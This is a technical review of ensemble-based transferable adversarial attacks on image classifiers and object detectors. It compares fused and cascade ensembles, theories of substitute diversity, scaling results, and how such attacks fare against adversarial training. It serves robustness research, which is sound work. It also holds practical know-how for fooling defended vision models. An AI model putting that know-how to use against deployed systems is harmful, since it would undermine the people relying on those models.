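One comparison in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) keeps the total at 28 models while raising the number of different networks from four to six and then eight. CSA, one of the methods tested, attacks several checkpoints of each network, which are copies saved during training. Its average success rate rose with each increase, as did those of the other methods. However, three of the original four networks were small, and the first two added were Swin-T and a 101-layer ResNet, so the gains may be due partly to better substitutes rather than to variety alone.

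Ensembles are hard to match for quality because there is no reliable measure of quality other than the transfer rate itself. A substitute's accuracy predicted transfer poorly in experiments by Papernot and colleagues, and its resistance to attack seems to be no better a predictor. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box attacks, and compares this ranking with how well adversarial examples made on the models transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack.

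### Splitting the loss into vulnerability and diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theoretical argument for using many varied substitutes. They treat the substitutes and the target as draws from one distribution of possible models. Write L_P(x) for the average loss of picture x over that whole distribution, and x_best for the picture within the budget that makes this average highest. The transferability error of an adversarial example x* is the shortfall from the best:

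$$TE(x^{*}) = L_P(x_{\text{best}}) - L_P(x^{*})$$

The attacker cannot calculate L_P, because it covers models the attacker does not have. The attacker instead maximises L_E, the average loss over N substitutes, and hopes that L_E is close to L_P.

Now suppose there are two labels, −1 and +1, and that the loss is the squared difference between a model's output f and the correct label y. Write f̄ for the average output over the distribution. Each model's error then has two parts:

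$$f - y = (f - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - y)$$

Squaring this gives the squares of both parts and a cross term, 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − y). The second factor is the same for every model and the first averages to zero, so the cross term disappears from the average. This leaves

$$L_P(x^{*}) = \underbrace{(\bar{f} - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f - \bar{f})^2\right]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

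Since L_P(x_best) is fixed, raising either term while holding the other constant lowers the transferability error. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse. They add that strength and diversity trade off against each other, much as bias and variance do in ordinary machine learning.

Suppose, for example, that two models output −0.8 and +0.2 for an altered picture whose correct label is +1. Their average is −0.3, so vulnerability is (−0.3 − 1)² = 1.69. Each output lies 0.5 from the average, so diversity is 0.5² = 0.25. The two terms add up to 1.94, which is also the average of the models' losses, 3.24 and 0.64.

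This argument has a weakness. Suppose both models output −0.3 for a second picture. Vulnerability is still 1.69, but diversity is 0, so the theory rates this picture as less transferable than the first. Yet if a model's answer is the sign of its output, the second picture fools both models and the first fools only one. In this example, disagreement raises the average loss because squaring gives extra weight to the larger error, but it reduces the number of models fooled.

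The split also applies to a single picture and a fixed distribution of models. More varied substitutes do not change that distribution, so they can help only by leading the attacker to a better picture, and the split does not prove that they will.

Yao and colleagues show that a similar split holds for the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a picture with one correct label, it connects two of the fused attacks described earlier:

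$$J_{\text{loss}} = J_{\text{logit}} + \text{diversity}$$

Averaging logits with equal weights gives the normalised geometric mean of the models' probabilities, which is the average that this version of the theory uses. An attacker who averages losses therefore maximises vulnerability plus diversity, while one who averages logits maximises vulnerability alone. If one of two models gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the other 10%, the average loss is about 1.16, and more than three-quarters of it is diversity. But Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best. This suggests that rewarding disagreement while crafting the image does not help, though using varied models still may.

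### A bound that tightens with more models

The second part of the theory concerns the gap between L_E and L_P. Because x* has the highest average loss on the substitutes, its transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between L_E and L_P on any picture. To limit that gap, Yao and colleagues use a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

$$R_N = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{x} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, \ell(f_i(x), y)\right]$$

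Here ℓ is the loss and each σ_i is +1 or −1, set by a coin toss. R_N is large if, however the tosses come out, it is easy to find an image with a high loss on the +1 models and a low loss on the −1 models. An adversarial example can then exploit the peculiarities of particular substitutes. For networks of a given depth and weight size, the upper bound on R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and smaller weights also lower this bound.

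In one version of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$TE(x^{*}) \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{H}}{\delta}}$$

where β is the largest possible loss. H measures how much the models depend on each other. It equals 1 if they are independent and grows with dependence. The bound therefore becomes tighter with more models, simpler models and less dependence between them. This last condition is how diversity enters the bound, and it differs from the variance of outputs in the split.

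Standard generalisation results assume independent samples. Yao and colleagues avoid that assumption because models that learn the same task tend to succeed on the same easy pictures and fail on the same hard ones. In a simplified example, they suppose that part of the ensemble is fixed and the rest varies freely. The penalty for dependence fades as the ensemble grows if the fixed part grows more slowly than the whole, for example in proportion to the logarithm of N, but it remains if the fixed part is always the same share of the ensemble.

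The bound indicates the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to help an attacker choose between three substitutes and five. With β = 1, δ = 0.05 and fully independent models, the square-root term alone is about 3.1 for 18 models, although the transferability error can never exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only at 171 models, and the bound also adds a term for complexity.

### Tests on 54 small models

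Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For each dataset, they trained 54 models, one for every combination of six architectures, three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The architectures were fully connected networks with one, two or three hidden layers and convolutional networks with one, two or three convolutional layers. The target was a ResNet-18, which is much deeper than any of the substitutes.

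One set of experiments ran a momentum attack for 20 steps and recorded the success rate, loss and diversity after each step. Success rate and loss rose together, but diversity followed no common pattern. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, diversity first rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for the fully connected networks. For the convolutional networks, it fell under weak weight decay and rose under stronger decay. Diversity was also only about a tenth the size of the loss.

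Another set of experiments used up to 18 models in a single attack, and the success rate rose with the number of models on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability.

At these proportions, doubling the diversity term raises the total loss by about 9% if diversity is a tenth of vulnerability, and by about 1% if it is a hundredth. Nearly all the improvement must therefore appear in the vulnerability term, as the models' average output moves further from the correct label. Varied substitutes could still cause that movement indirectly, because they might steer the attack towards features that many models share, but the size of the diversity term doesn't measure this effect.

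Yao and colleagues added the models in an order that makes the effect of ensemble size harder to judge. They started with fully connected networks and then added convolutional ones. The target was also convolutional, so the later additions resembled it more closely. Adding the models in random order would have separated the benefit of a larger ensemble from the benefit of members that better match the target.

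Substitutes can evidently be too simple as well as too complex. When Yao and colleagues limited the size of each substitute's weight vectors to 0.1, the models they attacked still classified 92.05% of altered pictures correctly on average. Relaxing the limit to 1.0 made the attack stronger, reducing this accuracy to 77.85%, but a limit of 5.0 raised it to 80.45%.

Fine-tuning three ImageNet substitutes with a loss that favours probabilities of exactly zero for most labels raised the success rate of a momentum attack from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50 and from 37.3% to 39.0% on a vision transformer. It also made the substitutes' weights smaller. Some of this small gain in success rate may come from the extra training, since a few more epochs also produced the much larger gains of LGV.

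### How quickly the returns diminish

A simple model of averaging explains why number and variety depend on each other. Suppose each substitute's gradient at a colour value consists of a part that the target shares and a deviation peculiar to that substitute. Write σ² for the variance of the deviations and c for the correlation between any two of them. The variance that remains after averaging N gradients is

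$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{N}\right)$$

| Substitutes | Variance left if c = 0.2 | Variance left if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 85% |
| 8 | 30% | 83% |
| 64 | 21% | 80% |

Two dissimilar substitutes remove more of the unwanted variance than 64 similar ones. In both columns, the first few substitutes added bring most of the benefit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of number on a larger scale. (They are a different group from the Liu and Chen who proposed the fused ensemble in 2016.) They collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and drew ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 at random. They then made targeted adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven other models. The attack combined the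 Common Weakness Attack with random changes to the picture's frequencies. They found that the success rate fits

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log N + C$$

where α and C depend on the target and the desired label. Each doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 8 points, the second substitute adds 8 by itself, while the 32 substitutes from the 33rd to the 64th add 8 between them, or a quarter of a point each.

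The fit is good but not exact. Its mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale where 1 is complete success, so it was typically off by five or six percentage points. Results also varied a good deal between small ensembles, depending on which models were drawn. An attacker with three or four substitutes may therefore gain more from choosing them well than from adding another.

Liu, Chen and colleagues chose the models at random, so the average quality of the members should not rise with the size of the ensemble. Their evidence on the effect of ensemble size is therefore stronger than that of Hang and colleagues or Yao and colleagues. But it does not separate number from variety, because a larger draw usually covers more of the model families in the collection, which includes eight RegNets, seven VGG networks and five ResNets.

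Liu, Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical result that the shortfall from the best possible loss averages about D/(2N) for a picture with D colour values and N substitutes. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 64 substitutes, the formula gives 1,176, far above any loss in the experiments. It holds only as N becomes very large, and it assumes that the substitutes are drawn independently from one distribution of models. They accept that public ImageNet models do not strictly satisfy that assumption, and present the theory as motivation for the logarithmic rule rather than a derivation of it.

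The logarithmic rise in success rate has to stop at 100%, and easy attacks reach that limit quickly. For untargeted attacks, Liu, Chen and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend, because larger budgets soon brought success close to 100%. A very large ensemble may therefore add little to an untargeted attack on an undefended target at the common budget of 16/255, whereas a targeted attack leaves more room for improvement.

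The benefit also depends on how the attacker combines the models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that, with plain averaging and momentum, the substitutes' gradients increasingly cancelled each other as the ensemble grew towards 30 models, until the combined gradient was close to zero. Success still rose with the number of models, but it was lower and did not follow the logarithmic line. Success did follow the line with SVRE and the Common Weakness Attack, which reduce conflict between gradients. In a cascade, similar conflicts would make steps undo one another, as happened to pixel 3 in the four-pixel example.

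A better method can outweigh extra substitutes. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which targets systems that process both pictures and text, reports 81.4% success with three substitutes and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. Even with one, its attack did better than an older method with three, which reached 46.2%. In a setting that required less computation, its attack with three substitutes narrowly beat a method with six, by 71.7% to 69.7%.

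An attacker doesn't need to use every substitute at every step. When Yang and colleagues drew three of four substitutes at random for each step, the average success rate was 45.2%, the same as when they used all four every time. Using the same three at every step gave 40.6%. Because training new architectures takes a lot of resources, Wang and colleagues recommend making varied copies of a few base networks as a practical compromise.

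### Choosing substitutes by their gradients

Yao and colleagues point out that earlier papers seem to contradict each other on diversity. Li and colleagues try to increase it with ghost networks, and Tang and colleagues argue that differences between the perturbations from separate models help transfer. But Xiong and colleagues reduce the variance between gradients, and AdaEA filters out gradients that conflict. Yao and colleagues explain this by the trade-off in their theory between vulnerability and diversity, since an attacker may favour either one.

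Another explanation is that these methods act at different stages. An attacker can first choose models that have learned different things, and then reduce the conflict between their gradients at each step. SVRE and AdaEA only reduce the conflict, and both start from several distinct networks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two stages. They design camouflage that hides a car from object detectors, models that locate and label objects in a picture. They run most of their tests in a driving simulator. They compare two detectors by the cosine similarity of the detectors' gradients on the same pictures.

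The selection method starts with the least similar pair of detectors in a pool of candidates. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any detector already in the ensemble is lowest, until the ensemble is large enough.

Suppose A and C form the first pair. B has a similarity of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to C, while D has 0.3 to A and 0.4 to C. D joins the ensemble because its highest similarity to either model is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for B. B is less similar to C than D is, but it largely duplicates A.

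An ensemble of Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have closely related designs, transferred far less well than pairs that included more distinct models such as YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Adding a third and then a fourth substitute clearly improved the attack, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between RTMDet's gradients and those of the other four detectors. Four is not a general limit, since a fifth detector with more distinct gradients might have helped.

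Low similarity among substitutes does not by itself make an attack stronger. TACO, an earlier ensemble method, transferred less well than a single-substitute method when it was given a set of very different detectors. The researchers attribute this to conflicting gradients, which are especially harmful in camouflage because the attacker can change only the car's surface. Their method therefore realigns the gradients and balances their strengths separately in small patches of the surface. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it succeeded on 82.08% of pictures against convolutional detectors outside the ensemble, compared with 70.95% when they aligned the whole surface at once.

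The test may also overstate the benefit of this selection method. The black-box targets were the detectors left over after the selection. Because the procedure picks the most unusual detectors as substitutes, the remaining targets are probably more typical and perhaps easier to fool. The results fit this explanation. The attack succeeded 76.81% of the time on its own substitutes, but 82.08% on the other convolutional detectors and 79.99% on the other transformers. A fairer test would set the targets aside before selecting the substitutes.

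Similarity to the target is different from similarity among the substitutes. In attacks with a single substitute, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that Swin-T, a transformer, worked better against convolutional detectors than YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were closer than YOLOv3's to those of the other convolutional detectors in the pool. The best single substitute therefore has gradients similar to those of the likely targets, while a second substitute is most useful if it adds something the first lacks.

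Someone testing their own model can measure how similar the substitutes are to it and to each other. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations use more than two substitutes, with at least one very similar to their model and at least one very different. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment, which compares the patterns of activity inside two networks. An outside attacker has no access to the target's inner layers, so they can make this comparison only between substitutes.

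## Which construction wins when the two are compared directly?

Hang and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the cascade transferred much better than those from the parallel ensemble. Later tests gave mixed results. In a targeted attack on ImageNet, alternating between substitutes did far worse than attacking them together, but in an untargeted attack it did slightly better. The tests differ in the attacker's goal, the number of steps, the amount of computation and the number of distinct models, and most change several of these at once.

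The later tests also replace the stack parallel ensemble, which combines the substitutes only once, with a fused one, which combines them before every step. The cascade's win in 2018 therefore doesn't imply that it would beat a fused ensemble.

### Digits and traffic signs

Hang and colleagues found that the cascade had a much higher transfer rate than the parallel ensemble, and that both did better than attacks on a single substitute. They tested ensembles of three and five substitutes on four datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs, using convolutional networks as substitutes and targets. Cascades built from the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred better than those built from FGSM. I-FGSM had the lowest transfer rate.

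The parallel ensemble did worse than the cascade even though it had one more substitute. But the cascade took more steps and may have changed the images more. The FGSM comparison uses the same perturbation setting, α, for both constructions. If α limits each step but not the total change, the nine steps of a three-substitute cascade can change an image much more than the parallel ensemble's two.

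The Carlini–Wagner comparison has a similar problem. It uses the same confidence setting, κ, for both constructions. κ sets the margin by which the wrong label must lead but doesn't limit how much the image may change, so the comparison doesn't show which construction makes better use of a given perturbation budget.

### A targeted attack on ImageNet

The parallel attack easily beat the cascade attack in *A New Ensemble Method for Concessively Targeted Multi-model Attack*. Both attacks altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16. The three substitutes were an ordinary Inception v3, an adversarially trained Inception v3, and a far more robust ResNeXt from Facebook. The black-box targets were an ordinary Inception v1 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2.

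The attacker in this test wants a particular wrong label but accepts any other wrong label as a partial success. A picture scores 1 if the target model returns the chosen label, 0.5 if it returns a different wrong label, and 0 if it returns the correct one. If 6.2% of pictures get the chosen label and 32.7% get another wrong label, the overall score is 6.2 + 32.7/2 = 22.55 out of 100.

The paper calls averaging the losses a "bagging attack" and alternating between models a "stacking attack". Its stacking attack therefore resembles the cascade, not the stack parallel ensemble. The table shows the percentage of pictures given the chosen label, the percentage given another wrong label, and the score.

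| Attack | Goal on the robust substitute | Inception v1 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Chosen label | 6.2 / 32.7 / 22.55 | 7.5 / 23.7 / 19.35 |
| Alternating | Chosen label | 0.9 / 11.3 / 6.55 | 0.5 / 14.0 / 7.5 |
| Parallel | Any wrong label | 3.7 / 41.3 / 24.35 | 5.0 / 32.0 / 21.0 |
| Alternating | Any wrong label | 5.0 / 39.3 / 24.65 | 5.3 / 27.7 / 19.15 |
| Hybrid | Any wrong label | 6.7 / 40.5 / 26.95 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 23.35 |

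When the attacker sought the chosen label on all three substitutes, the alternating attack scored less than half as high as the parallel attack on both targets. It still produced the chosen label 99.5% of the time on the ordinary Inception v3, an easy substitute, but it transferred poorly.

The gap nearly disappeared when the attacker sought only a wrong label on the robust substitute. This raised the alternating attack's score by 18.1 points on Inception v1 and the parallel attack's by only 1.8. With 1,000 pictures, the remaining 0.3-point difference on Inception v1 means little. If any wrong label counts as a full success, the parallel attack is still slightly ahead, with 45.0% against 44.3% on Inception v1 and 37.0% against 33.0% on the other target.

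The researchers argue that the easy models mainly determine the gradient of an averaged loss, so the robust model has little influence. An alternating attacker instead takes separate, full-size steps against the robust model. That model almost never predicted the chosen label, so these steps may mostly have interfered with progress against the other two models. The same steps became useful when the attacker had a goal it could reach. This account fits the scores, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by removing the robust substitute.

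The number of steps may also have contributed. The researchers ran the standard attacks for 100 iterations, which takes 300 gradient calculations when the attacker averages three models. The paper does not specify whether one iteration of the alternating attack covers one model or all three. If it covers one, the alternating attack used a third as many gradient calculations.

### Hybrids

The hybrid in the table is BAST ("bagging and stacking ensemble"). In each round, the attacker averages the losses of the two easier substitutes and takes two steps towards the chosen label, then takes one step on the robust substitute towards any wrong label. When both attacks used the same goal for each substitute, the hybrid scored 2.6 points more than the parallel attack on Inception v1 and 2.35 more on Inception-ResNet v2. Its lead over the fully targeted parallel attack was larger, at 4.4 and 4.0 points,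 but part of that comes from the hybrid's easier goal on the robust substitute.

The researchers also varied how often the attacker switches between the two groups, while keeping the total at 200 steps divided equally between them.

| Steps on one group before switching | Score on Inception v1 | Score on Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 22.95 | 18.1 |

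All three versions calculate the same number of gradients, so the difference comes from the switching. Longer runs on one group gave worse results. This may be a weakness of the Carlini–Wagner cascade, where the attacker completes an optimisation on one substitute before moving to the next. On digits and traffic signs, however, that cascade transferred better than the FGSM version, which switches after every step.

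*A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019) describes a hybrid attack on models that produce images rather than labels, such as those that turn a map into a satellite photograph or predict which parts of a picture people will look at. The attacker divides the substitutes into groups of four, fuses the models within each group, and passes the altered picture from one group to the next, along with running totals of the gradients. This is a form of targeted attack, because the aim is to make the target respond as if it had received a different picture.

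The hybrid did more damage than ordinary parallel ensembles on all four datasets when the average change per pixel was the same. The difference was clearest against SALICON, a system that predicts where people look. Its predictions for unaltered pictures had a correlation of 0.775 with the correct maps. The table shows how much each attack reduced this correlation.

| Number of groups | Best parallel attack | Hybrid | Difference |
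|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 0.302 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 0.418 | 0.124 |

With only one group, the attacker has no other group to pass the image to, so the small lead must come from other features of the attack, such as its disruption of the models' inner layers. The lead grew with the number of groups, though only barely on one of the three image-translation datasets. This growth would be expected if passing the image between groups helps, but Che and colleagues also allowed larger perturbations as they added groups, which could have widened an existing lead.

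### One model at a time against a fused ensemble

Zhang and colleagues compared the two constructions in an untargeted attack on ImageNet. They used ten iterations of momentum FGSM and four substitutes: ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet. The targets were two other convolutional networks and two transformers. Attacking the substitutes one at a time had a success rate of 85.2%, compared with 82.3% for the best fused ensemble.

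The other two fused ensembles reached only 72.4% and 73.5%, so what was averaged mattered more than whether the models were fused or attacked in sequence. Zhang and colleagues rank averaging logits above averaging probabilities or losses, as Dong and colleagues had done. Testing the sequential attack against only the weakest fused ensemble would have shown a lead of 12.8 points, instead of the 2.9-point lead over the strongest.

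Shuffling the substitutes raised the sequential attack's success rate to 87.8%. (The gain is 1.6 points in the paper's text but 2.6 in its table.) Applying different random shifts, rotations and other changes to the picture for each model also improved the fused attack. The best fused ensemble then reached 86.5%, better than the sequential attack without shuffling.

The benefit of shuffling was smaller in a test on five defended models. Zhang and colleagues started with a combination of seven tricks and removed them one by one. Shuffling was the sixth they removed, and average success then fell by only about half a point.

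They explain the sequential attack's lead by comparing the attack to a greedy strategy. With few iterations, they argue, raising one model's loss at a time is more efficient than optimising all the models together. They also cite saliency maps as evidence, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. In their example, the map for the sequential attack covers a larger area than the map for averaged logits. One example is weak evidence, and comparing the attacks over different numbers of iterations would test the greedy explanation directly.

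It is also unclear how many steps the sequential attack took. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that their approach uses all the models in each iteration. If this applies here, the sequential attack took 40 small steps, the fused attack took ten, and both attacks needed 40 gradient calculations in total. If each iteration used one model instead, the sequential attack needed only ten gradient calculations. Either way, it did not win by calculating more gradients, though it may have benefited from taking more steps.

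Momentum makes the two approaches more alike because the attacker keeps a running total of gradients, so each step in the sequential attack also depends on the models used in earlier steps. The FGSM cascade of Hang and colleagues does not use momentum, so the result for the sequential attack may not apply to it.

Li and colleagues compared the two constructions more cleanly, using their ghost networks and a budget of 8. They ran every attack for ten steps and recorded the relative amount of computation each required. The table gives average black-box success with momentum across six original networks, each attacked separately.

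| Networks used | Distinct networks | Gradients calculated | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network at every step | 1 | 10 | 23.7% |
| A different ghost at each step | 10 | 10 | 30.7% |
| The same ten ghosts, fused at every step | 10 | 100 | 33.9% |
| Ten new ghosts, fused at each step | 100 | 100 | 44.3% |

When both attacks used ten distinct networks, fusing the networks beat the sequential attack by 3.2 points but required ten times as many gradient calculations. Replacing the ghost networks at every step then added 10.4 points without more gradient calculations. Across the six networks, this gain ranged from 2.9 points for Inception-ResNet v2 to 23.0 for ResNet-152.

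Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they fused five different networks and held out a sixth. Using a new ghost of each network at every step raised the average attack success rate from 73.1% to 82.2%, again with hardly any extra computation.

### Changing the models between steps

Yang and colleagues separate two kinds of diversity that earlier comparisons mixed together. Within-iteration diversity comes from the m distinct models the attacker uses at each iteration, and cross-iteration diversity comes from the n distinct models used over the whole attack. An ordinary fused ensemble has n = m. A cascade of k different substitutes has m = 1 and n = k, so all its diversity is cross-iteration.

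To measure both, they use the cosine similarity S between gradients. Write g_{i,t} for the gradient of the i-th model used at step t. Then

$$D_i = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} S\left(g_{i,t},\, g_{j,t}\right), \qquad D_c = S\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} g_{i,t},\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} g_{i,t+1}\right)$$

D_i compares the models within one step, and D_c compares the average gradients of two successive steps. Lower values mean more diversity.

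Their test with a pool of four substitutes included four defended targets. Attacks on these targets succeeded 30.8% of the time with the same three substitutes at every step, 35.1% with three redrawn from the pool at each step, and 35.2% with all four at every step. The improvement came almost entirely from using a fourth model at some point in the attack, not from using more models per step.

The similarity measure, D_c, is less convincing than the success rates. Adding the fourth model lowered D_c only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, on a scale where identical directions give 1. D_c was already close to zero when the attacker used the same three models at both steps, so it hardly reflects whether the models have changed, and the number of distinct models is a simpler guide.

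Yang and colleagues based their Selective Ensemble Attack on this idea. Their main experiment used 20 public convolutional networks, a budget of 16 and ten momentum steps. They compared four fixed substitutes, four drawn afresh at each step, and all 20 at every step.

Four of the eight target models were defended. Two had undergone ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made using other models. One used a denoiser to clean each picture before classification, and one used randomised smoothing, in which a model classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common result.

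| Target | Same 4 every step | 4 of 20, redrawn | All 20 every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| ViT-Base | 54.7 | 77.3 | 85.5 |
| Swin-Base | 52.0 | 78.6 | 87.4 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 78.3 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| Denoiser | 86.4 | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 59.6 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
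| Average | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |

Redrawing the models closed about three-quarters of the gap between four fixed models and all 20, with a fifth of the computation needed for all 20. It helped most on the two transformers, where four fixed convolutional networks did worst. The average gain was almost the same on the defended targets (15.7 points) as on the others (15.9).

These figures come from the momentum attack, which benefited most. Across eight base attacks, redrawing the models raised success by 8.5 points on average. The smallest gain was 3.0 points, for an attack that already succeeded 92.9% of the time with four fixed substitutes.

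### Visiting the models within each step

Some attacks keep the same substitutes throughout but use them one after another within each step. Yang and colleagues tested three such attacks with four fixed substitutes and momentum. All three succeeded more often than plain fusing, which succeeded 72.6% of the time. SMER reached 80.4% and SVRE 79.8%, but the Common Weakness Attack was only slightly better than plain fusing, at 73.2%.

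Wang and colleagues found no such advantage in their benchmark, which used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 as substitutes. On four undefended transformers, plain averaging had an average success rate of 54.4%, compared with 54.2% for SVRE, 55.3% for SMER and 39.7% for the Common Weakness Attack. They nevertheless conclude that equal-weight averaging is "suboptimal" and that methods such as these three outperform it, which their own figures do not support.

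Ghost networks and LGV both use many variants one after another, and the benchmark also ranks them below plain averaging. This is probably not a fair test of sequential attacks. The ghost-network examples fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception v3 only 51.6%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues made them on variants of ResNet-50 alone. The plain-averaging examples fooled all four substitutes at least 99.4% of the time.

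### Explaining the disagreement

The table shows how far the main comparisons controlled for steps, models and computation. In each cell, the first figure is for the sequential or changing attack and the second is for the parallel or fixed one.

| Comparison | Successive steps | Distinct models | Gradients calculated | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang and colleagues, FGSM, k = 3 | 9 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 9 and 4 | Cascade |
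| Li and colleagues, ten ghosts | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 100 | Fused |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 or 40, and 10 | 4 and 4 | 10 or 40, and 40 | Sequential |
| Yang and colleagues, four per step | 10 and 10 | About 18 and 4 | 40 and 40 | Changing |

The best-tested explanation is the number of distinct models. Yang and colleagues isolated its effect by drawing two of 20 models at each step, with or without repeats across steps. Over ten steps, this uses about 13 distinct models on average if repeats are allowed and all 20 if they aren't. Avoiding repeats raised the success rate from 83.5% to 85.5%, with the same pool, number of steps and number of gradient calculations.

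Distinct models matter, but SVRE and SMER also seem to benefit from having every substitute available within a step. When Yang and colleagues drew three of four substitutes at each step, SVRE fell from 56.4% to 53.7% and SMER from 56.0% to 51.1%, although both still used all four models over the course of the attack. Plain averaging lost nothing under the same change.

Extra computation cannot explain the advantage of changing models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, attacks that redrew two models between steps succeeded 82.4% of the time and took 5.3 minutes, including the time to load new models, while attacks with four fixed models succeeded 72.7% of the time and took 5.4 minutes. Redrawing two models also gave a higher success rate in no more time with six of the other seven base attacks.

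The attacker's goal probably explains much of the alternating attack's failure on ImageNet, because relaxing the goal for one substitute nearly closed the gap. But fixed models are not always better for targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues ran a 100-step targeted attack on four adversarially trained models. It succeeded 22.1% of the time with three fixed substitutes, 33.1% with three drawn from a pool of four, and 30.4% with two drawn from that pool. Their attack fused at least two models at each step, and none of the substitutes was adversarially trained. Either difference could explain why changing models helped here while alternating failed in the other test.

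Hang and colleagues did not match the number of steps, so its effect on their comparison remains untested.

The choice of substitutes also makes results hard to compare between papers. Yang and colleagues tested five sets of four networks, fusing all four at every step. Average success ranged from 65.6% for four VGG networks to 78.5% for networks from four different families, even though the VGG set's targets included one of its own members, VGG-19. With the same five sets, drawing three networks at each step instead of using a fixed three added 3.7 to 4.9 points. A different choice of substitutes could therefore outweigh the 2.9-point lead that Zhang and colleagues found for attacking one model at a time.

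## How much of the attack survives on a defended target?

A classifier's owner can defend against adversarial examples by training the classifier to resist them, or by cleaning or randomising each image before classifying it. Extra substitutes help a great deal against some of these defences and hardly at all against others. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, how the attacker trained the substitutes matters far more than how the attack combines them.

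### Hardening the classifier

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary pictures. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

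Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM, often with a random starting point. With ten attack steps, each update of the weights takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Awad and colleagues use a "free" version that needs less computation. It shows the network each batch of pictures four times and uses each gradient calculation both to strengthen the perturbation and to update the weights.

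Replacing the iterative attack with a single FGSM step takes even less computation, but it can leave the network vulnerable. Because the network being trained also supplies the gradient for its own adversarial examples, its training loss can fall in two ways. Its decision boundaries can move further from the images, as intended, or its loss surface can become so irregular around each image that the gradient no longer points towards the nearby adversarial examples. The second outcome is called gradient masking. FGSM then fails against the network, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them using a substitute's gradient.

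Florian Tramèr and others proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2018 in response to this problem. The trainer adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. Masking the new network's gradient does not reduce the loss on these examples, because their gradients come from the other networks. A black-box attacker would also send transferred examples, so the defence is designed to resist transferred attacks. However, the network trains only on examples from a few fixed models, usually made in a single step.

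Hang and colleagues attacked a target defended by ensemble adversarial training and report that both the cascade and the parallel ensemble still fooled it. They conclude that this defence does not make a classifier much more robust. Later work supports them, since an attack that averaged 20 public networks fooled two ImageNet targets with the same defence more than 95% of the time.

That later success also makes the 2018 result weaker evidence for the two constructions, because many other attacks get past this defence too. The attackers had a further advantage if they trained their substitutes on the defended target's outputs, as they did in their other experiments. The substitutes would then have imitated the hardened boundaries, unlike the fixed networks used in the defence. The experiment provides little evidence about targets trained against iterative attacks.

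### Cleaning or randomising the picture

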